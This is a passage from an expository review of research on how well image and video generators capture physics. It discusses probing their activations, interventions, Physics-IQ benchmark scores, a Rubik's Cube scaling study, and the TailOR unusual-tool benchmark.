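Each of the seven generators has its own style, so a probe could score well by recognising which one made a video. Tang and colleagues therefore trained separate probes on each generator's videos, and the AUC ranged from 0.534 to 0.712. When probes trained on one generator's videos were tested on another's, the AUC averaged only 0.538. Visual quality did not account for the signal, but much of it seems specific to each generator's kinds of mistake.

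### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe learns too, and a powerful one may learn the task from almost any rich set of activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for probes of language models called a control task. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels have nothing to do with what the network learned, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The useful figure is the difference, which Hewitt and Liang called selectivity:

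$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 90 per cent on the real task reveals little about the network if it also scores 85 per cent on arbitrary labels, but much more if it scores only 55 per cent on them.

The studies of generators use related checks. Chen and colleagues used an untrained network, and Punzo and colleagues trained attentive probes on random labels. Kneifl and colleagues shuffled the correct values across videos and refitted every probe, which lowered the average $R^2$ to −0.056. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* relies mainly on the comparison with autoencoder latents, and Ghorbani's result weakens that comparison.

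How the data is split into training and test sets also matters, because IntPhys clips come in matched sets with the same room and objects. For their layer-by-layer probes, Joseph and colleagues used grouped cross-validation, which keeps related clips on the same side of the split. Kneifl and colleagues kept all frames of a video together. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* describes a random split with a fixed seed and does not specify whether matched clips stayed together.

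If matched clips were split between the training and test data, the score could be too low or too high. If the possible clip of a pair was in the training data and the impossible one in the test data, a probe that merely recognised the room would wrongly label the test clip "possible". However, a probe trained on several clips from one room could also learn a distinction that works only there, which would inflate its test score. Repeating the experiment with whole matched sets held out would show whether the 81 per cent score is reliable.

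### Readable information and used information

None of these checks shows that a network uses the information a probe reads. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* tested this by adding random noise to one transformer block at a time while the model generated a video. It then ran the new video backwards and measured how much the probes' plausibility scores fell. In WAN-1.3B, noise in blocks 3 to 5 had the largest effect, while block 22 was the easiest to read. In LTX-Video, the most readable block was near the middle, where noise had the least effect.

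The mismatch is a reason not to assume that a model computes physics in the layer where physical information is easiest to read. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use that information. Noise added to an early block passes through every later one, so it can damage a video in ways unrelated to physics. The damage was also scored by probes, which may react to an odd-looking video as they would to a physically impossible one.

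More specific interventions change only the probed quantity. Kneifl and colleagues could reverse which way the ball rolled in the generated video by adding the probe's direction for rolling left or right to the activations. The generator therefore uses at least some of what the probe reads about this quantity. They report no such control over gravity, which is closer to a law of motion than the direction of a roll is.

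Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 encodes direction across so many dimensions that changing one of them has almost no effect. When they edited the network's activations along the directions of 20 probes together, a separate probe's reading went from 83 degrees off the target to 12 degrees off. This shows that the edit altered the network's general code for direction, but it doesn't show that any prediction changed.

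They also blocked attention between nearby moments in the layers where direction first becomes readable. Accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3 to 51.9 per cent, while accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell only from 33.7 to 30.3. The network evidently needs those connections to compare moments.

Tang and colleagues steered sampling with a probe, a small network trained on human ratings to judge plausibility from the generator's activations. During sampling, they nudged the noisy latent in whatever direction raised the probe's score. Together with early removal of low-scoring samples, this raised CogVideoX-5B's score on a physics benchmark from 0.363 to 0.496. Removal alone had given 0.365, so nearly all of the gain came from the nudging. On Wan 2.1, nudging added nothing. The gain on CogVideoX-5B suggests that the generator could produce more plausible videos than it usually does,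 but it needed guidance from a separate network to do so.

### Recognising a violation and choosing a future

These probes and FlipTest set different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to clash. A probe on a reversed clip uses activations from every frame, including those in which an object vanishes or changes shape. In FlipTest, a video model receives a single frame and must generate what comes next, and the models mostly showed the same outcome whether a cube was safely on a desk or past its edge. Similarly, a person can see that a cube in a film is floating without being able to judge from a photograph whether it was about to fall.

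Using clips of collisions, Kneifl and colleagues tried to read a ball's speed after a collision from the tokens for the moments before it. The readings were 51 to 80 per cent as good as those from the later moments, although the ball's speeds before and after the collision were nearly unrelated. Each token can draw on the entire clip through attention, so the earlier tokens could contain information about the later speed without the model having predicted it.

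Training may also favour recognition. At most noise levels, a video generator receives a noisy version of every frame and can lower its loss by inferring the motion from all of them. It has to predict the motion from the opening frame and prompt alone only when the other frames are almost pure noise. A large generator can detect a ball's speed even when the noise is 10,000 times as strong as the signal, so such cases may be a small part of its training. But generation starts from pure noise, and every later step builds on the motion set at that stage.

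Ghorbani studied what networks represent while they are making that choice. He used models that turn a sentence into the movements of a human skeleton, for which a program can calculate balance and falling exactly from the positions of the joints. At every step, such a model also has an estimate of the finished movement, much as an image generator does. He set out to show that the activations hold more physical information than this estimate, and measured

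$$\text{gain} = R^2(\text{estimate and layer}) - R^2(\text{estimate alone})$$

with equally well-tuned probes on both sides. (For yes-or-no quantities he used the AUC instead.) For balance and for whether the body was off the ground, the gain was at most 0.01. An earlier pilot with less data had pointed the other way. One exception was the rate at which jumping bodies fall, where the layers of one of the models added about 0.08 early in denoising, and this advantage faded as sampling went on.

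The probes in this study predicted the movement that the model went on to produce, whether it was right or wrong. In one example, a walking figure floats above the ground in the finished movement and already floats in the model's estimate a fifth of the way through generation. An accurate probe at that point would therefore predict the mistake, not a correct version that the model failed to draw. The result may not carry over to video generators, which are much larger than skeleton models and also have to render pixels. Probing a video model given one frame of a cube at the edge of a desk would show whether the overhang can be read from its activations before the wrong outcome appears.

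## Which errors shrink with scale

Image and video generators make fewer mistakes than they did two years ago. People who think generators learn world structure expected this, but a generator that only imitates its training clips should also fail less often as those clips cover more situations. Knowing which errors have become rarer, and why, helps decide between the two explanations.

### What "scale" can mean

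"Scale" refers to several changes that often happen together. A developer can add parameters, which are the network's adjustable weights, or train on more footage. More footage usually shows more kinds of scene, but a million extra clips of people talking would add no footage of breaking glass. V-JEPA 2, by contrast, learned to expect a ball in a closed box from 3,000 training steps on one narrow kind of clip. A developer can also use more computation at sampling time, for instance by generating eight clips and keeping the best.

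A new commercial version of a model may be larger, but it may also have a new text encoder, better captions or a language model that rewrites the user's prompt. Veo 3 solved far more mazes than Veo 2, but that comparison can't show how much of the gain came from size. To isolate size, researchers have to train networks of several sizes on the same data in the same way.

### Physics-IQ and its original scores

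The best-known record of progress in physical accuracy is Physics-IQ, a benchmark by Motamed and colleagues. They filmed 66 experiments in mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They recorded each experiment twice from three angles, in eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the final frame of that segment, usually with a description that leaves out the result. It then generates the remaining five seconds.

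A program marks the pixels that change in the real and generated videos. If $A$ is the area with motion in one video and $B$ the area in the other, their overlap is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

One measure uses this overlap for the whole clip, a second compares the videos frame by frame, a third accounts for the amount of motion in each place, and a fourth measures the squared difference in pixel values. Two films of the same experiment differ slightly, so the researchers scaled the total so that a second take scores 100.

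The best of the eight original models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that received several opening frames, scored 29.5. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8 from a single frame, and Sora came last with 10.0. Yet Sora's clips were the hardest for a vision-language model to tell from real footage. When it had to pick the generated clip from a pair, it was right 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, close to chance, and at least 74.8 per cent of the time for every other model.

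Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy. But with only eight models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Sora also lost points for cutting to other camera angles, which is not an error of physics. Single clips show more clearly that a video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. In one experiment, somebody lowers a burning match into water. Runway Gen 3 made a candle appear at the surface and catch fire, yet every frame looked convincing.

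### What raised the scores by 2026

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, corrected the benchmark. They rewrote unclear prompts, removed irrelevant motion from the reference films and gave every clip equal weight. For clip $n$, the new score is

$$s_n = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\!\left(1,\frac{r_n^{\text{MSE}}}{v_n^{\text{MSE}}}\right)+\sum_{M}\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_n^{M}}{r_n^{M}}\right)\right]$$

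where $M$ runs over the three overlap measures, $v_n$ compares the generated clip with the first take, and $r_n$ compares the second take with the first. The pixel error (MSE) is upside down because a lower error is better. The final score is the average over all clips, times 100.

The same model scores differently on the two versions of the benchmark. On the original, the highest score when Rädsch and colleagues wrote was 62.6, from a method that uses a separate world model to improve an existing generator's output at sampling time. On the corrected version, the highest score in late 2026 is 55.0, which *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) reached with the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.2. The best generators without such help were FLUX 3, with 51.1, and Odyssey 3 Pro, with 50.0.

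Several pairs of results on the corrected version show what different changes are worth:

| Change | Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Cosmos 3, Nano to Super | 37.3 | 42.7 |
| Larger model | Wan 2.2, 5 to 14 billion parameters | 27.7 | 32.2 |
| Best of several clips | Magi-1 | 30.2 | 33.7 |
| Best of eight clips | FLUX 3 | 51.1 | 54.7 |
| Best of eight clips | Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 | 54.7 |
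| Clearer prompts | Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| Clearer prompts | Wan 2.2, 14 billion | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Planned keyframes | Wan 2.2, 14 billion | 32.2 | 55.0 |
| Planned keyframes | Wan 2.2, 5 billion | 27.7 | 50.0 |

The size comparisons are confounded because the smaller Wan model also compresses its video more. Cosmos 3 Nano scored 29.1 in Rädsch and colleagues' own runs, eight points below the figure in the table, probably because the prompts were different. That difference is larger than the gap between Nano and Super. The selection method for Magi-1 was *GEOPHYS* (2026), a program that rates the physical plausibility of candidate clips.

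Keyframes, which are still pictures of chosen moments in the clip, produced by far the largest gain, 22.8 points. In K2V, a language model predicts the next five seconds and directs an image editor to draw these moments. Wan 2.2, with its weights unchanged, then fills in the frames between them. The gain is therefore evidence about the language model's knowledge, not about what Wan learned from video. When O'Mahony and colleagues replaced the language model and the editor with open-weight ones, the score on the central camera view fell from 56.0 to 40.2.

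Part of the gain has little to do with physical laws. Correcting the colours of the frames added 3.3 points, and extra measures to stop a resting scene from moving added 4.1. Between keyframes, Wan sometimes made a ball curve when it should have rolled straight.

A product's name does not reliably identify the system researchers are testing. Sora 2, for example, scored 42.8 on the original benchmark in October 2025, but with the same prompts it scored 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. Clearer prompts doubled the April score to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement, so much of the fall probably came from a change in how the service handled the camera rather than a loss of physical knowledge. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so nobody outside the company can rule out that a different network was running under the same name.

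### A Rubik's Cube at seven model sizes

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*. They trained video models from scratch on rendered clips of a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. Each clip starts with a solved cube and shows nine turns listed in the prompt. The camera shows only three of the six faces, so a sticker can go out of sight and reappear elsewhere. The starting position and the turns determine every later position, so a program can check each frame exactly.

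The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 20 million to about a billion parameters, on up to 8 million clips, each used once. At every size they trained an autoregressive model, which generates a clip piece by piece, and a bidirectional one, which generates all the frames together, as most video generators do. Their main measure was frame accuracy, the share of turns after which all 12 visible stickers had the right colour.

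For a model of fixed size, more data soon stopped helping much. Going from 5 to 8 million clips raised the frame accuracy of a 120-million-parameter autoregressive model from 48.1 to 49.3 per cent. Larger models reached higher accuracy but needed more training before they began to improve. After about 0.1 petaflop-days of training (a petaflop-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations a second), a 70-million-parameter model was right 44.6 per cent of the time and the largest model 0.3 per cent. After 3.14 petaflop-days, the largest model reached 83.7 per cent.

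The training loss was a poor guide to these results. After 1.5 million clips, the largest autoregressive model had a lower loss on held-out clips than the 70-million model, but its frame accuracy was only 3.7 per cent, compared with 41.0 per cent for the smaller model.

To describe the trend, Guo and colleagues took the best accuracy $a$ at each level of training computation $C$ and fitted the curve

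$$1-a = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Doubling the computation multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$. They fitted the middle third and the final third of the results separately:

| Design and measure | $\alpha$, middle third | $\alpha$, final third | Petaflop-days for 98%, middle third | Petaflop-days for 98%, final third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, frame accuracy | 0.22 | 1.06 | 420,000 | 24 |
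| Autoregressive, all nine frames right | 0.12 | 0.79 | $1.4\times10^{14}$ | 249 |
| Bidirectional, frame accuracy | 0.18 | 0.09 | $2.2\times10^{7}$ | $2.2\times10^{14}$ |

Gains were speeding up for autoregressive models. Each doubling of computation roughly halved their single-frame error in the final third, compared with a 14 per cent cut in the middle third. Gains were levelling off for bidirectional models, with a cut of only 6 per cent per doubling at the end, and none of these models ever got all nine frames of a test clip right. The projections to 98 per cent depend too heavily on which points are fitted to be useful as forecasts, and Guo and colleagues present them only as illustrations.

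The difficulty of the cube lies mostly in keeping track of hidden stickers while generating video, rather than in learning the rules. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters that worked with lists of colours instead of pictures was right at least 94 per cent of the time after 20 turns. When all six faces were visible, the frame accuracy of one autoregressive video model rose from 34.7 to 93.4 per cent.

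Extra supervision could also replace much of the scale. The researchers trained a 20-million-parameter model to predict the colours of all the stickers and fed its predictions for the visible ones back into the generator. Its frame accuracy rose from 31.1 to 67.3 per cent on the same clips. A model with 550 million parameters needed 30 times as much computation to do as well without this help.

There are 18 options for the first turn in a clip and 15 for each later one, because the same face never turns twice in a row. That makes $18\times15^8$, or about 46 billion, sequences of nine turns, and 8 million clips cover fewer than one in 5,000 of them. Short openings are much easier to cover, since there are only 911,250 sequences of five turns. A model that could only repeat the exact openings in its training clips would still reach a frame accuracy of about 61 per cent. The largest autoregressive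 model did much better than that, so it must have learned something about how turns combine. The 120-million model reached only 49.3 per cent, so its score is not evidence that it learned this too.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar tools

The cube has a small, closed set of rules, and the training clips sampled its turns evenly. Ordinary footage is very uneven. Countless clips show hammers driving nails, but very few show somebody doing it with a heavy book. *TailOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on the difference between common and rare tool use. Each of its 80 tasks has the usual tool, two unusual tools that should work and two that should fail, such as a sponge for cutting a carrot.

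In the prediction setting, the prompt asks what will happen. In the description setting, it states the result, and the model only has to show it. A vision-language model then answered a checklist about each picture or video, and human raters did the same. The automated scores for interaction accuracy, which covers how the tool is used and what results, include these:

| Model | Setting | Usual tool | Unusual tool that works | Tool that should fail |
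|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 (images) | Prediction | 65% | 43% | 38% |
| Nano Banana 2 (images) | Description | 70% | 46% | 43% |
| Z-Image (images) | Prediction | 44% | 29% | 21% |
| Z-Image (images) | Description | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Sora 2 (video) | Prediction | 63% | 40% | 36% |
| Sora 2 (video) | Description | 64% | 38% | 37% |
| Wan 2.2 (video) | Prediction | 49% | 25% | 17% |
| Wan 2.2 (video) | Description | 46% | 24% | 23% |

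Li and colleagues conclude that the models store common pairings, such as hammer and nail, as whole patterns. A model with general rules would infer what an object can do from its rigidity or sharpness. The drop in interaction accuracy for unusual tools fits this conclusion, but the drop isn't specific to physics. A separate score, which mainly covers whether the right objects appear with the right properties in a workable arrangement, fell just as far. In the prediction setting, Sora 2's result on this score fell from 66 per cent with usual tools to 39 per cent with tools that should fail, while its interaction accuracy fell from 63 to 36 per cent.

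Stating the result hardly helped the video models, although it had helped a great deal in FlipTest. This may be because a cube falling off a desk is a common sight, which a model can draw once it is told the outcome, whereas a book driving in a nail is rare. The video models had trouble drawing the book even when they were told the result. Such errors should shrink as training data cover more unusual scenes, whether or not the models learn what makes a tool work.

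### Trends by kind of error

The evidence on each family of errors differs a good deal in quality:

| Errors | Trend | Change that best explains it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Fewer in newer models, still common in complicated scenes | Training on pairs of good and damaged bodies | Good for paired training, weak for size |
| Lettering | Rare in short texts, still common in long ones for most models | Encoders with letter information, more text in training | Strong for encoders, moderate for data |
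| Motion | Rare within the training range, persistent far outside it | More varied clips, planning by a language model | Strong in simulations, moderate for filmed scenes |
| State reading | No clear decline where small differences decide the outcome | Examples of failed actions, for robot models | Moderate for failure examples, very weak for size |
| Permanence | Persistent in general video models | Training that rewards the use of earlier frames | Strong in simple rendered scenes, weak elsewhere |

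The best evidence that larger models make fewer errors comes from the cube study, which concerns object permanence. The evidence on permanence is still mixed, since all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 lost track of a hidden ball almost immediately. For the other families of errors, there is clearer evidence for changing the network's inputs or training objective than for increasing its size.

### Learning rules or covering more cases

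A falling error rate fits both explanations, and wider coverage can produce a smooth curve on its own. Suppose that the $i$-th most common kind of scene has probability $c/i^2$, where $c$ is about 0.61, and that a generator gets a scene right only if its training included that kind. After $N$ clips, it has probably met every kind with a probability above $1/N$, which means those with $i$ below $\sqrt{cN}$. The kinds it hasn't met have a total probability of about

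$$\sum_{i>\sqrt{cN}}\frac{c}{i^2}\approx\sqrt{\frac{c}{N}}$$

Quadrupling the data therefore halves this generator's error, even though it never learns a rule. The kind of curve that Guo and colleagues fitted cannot distinguish this generator from one that does learn a rule.

Performance outside the training data can. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Video Generation for Self-Evolving World Models*, argue that scale alone is not enough and propose a measure of how much accuracy a model keeps there:

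$$M = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{A_{\text{out}}^{(r)}}{A_{\text{in}}}$$

$A_{\text{in}}$ is the accuracy on familiar cases, and $A_{\text{out}}^{(r)}$ is the accuracy on the $r$-th of $R$ unfamiliar test sets. TailOR's scores allow a rough version of this calculation, with usual tools as the familiar cases and unusual but workable tools as the unfamiliar ones. By the automated scores in the prediction setting, the four image models kept between 62 and 66 per cent of their accuracy on the unfamiliar cases, and the strongest model kept no more than the weakest, which would favour coverage as the explanation. But by the human scores, the weakest model kept 54 per cent and the strongest 71 per cent, which would favour the explanation that models learn rules.

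The ratio is also flawed as a way to compare models trained on different data. Clips of a coin turning a screw may be missing from one model's training data but present in another's larger collection. The second model would then keep more of its accuracy without having learned anything more general.

A better test keeps the relative distance from the training data fixed. Suppose a model is trained on balls with speeds of up to 4 and tested at 6, which is 1.5 times the maximum training speed. If a larger training set includes speeds of up to 6, the test speed should rise to 9. As the training set grows, the model's percentage error should shrink if it is learning the law of motion, but stay about the same if it is only covering more cases.

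Kang and colleagues' experiments with simulated balls come close to this test, and errors at speeds outside the training range did not reliably fall with scale. Another version of the test uses the cube. Models of every size train on nine turns and then have to generate 18.
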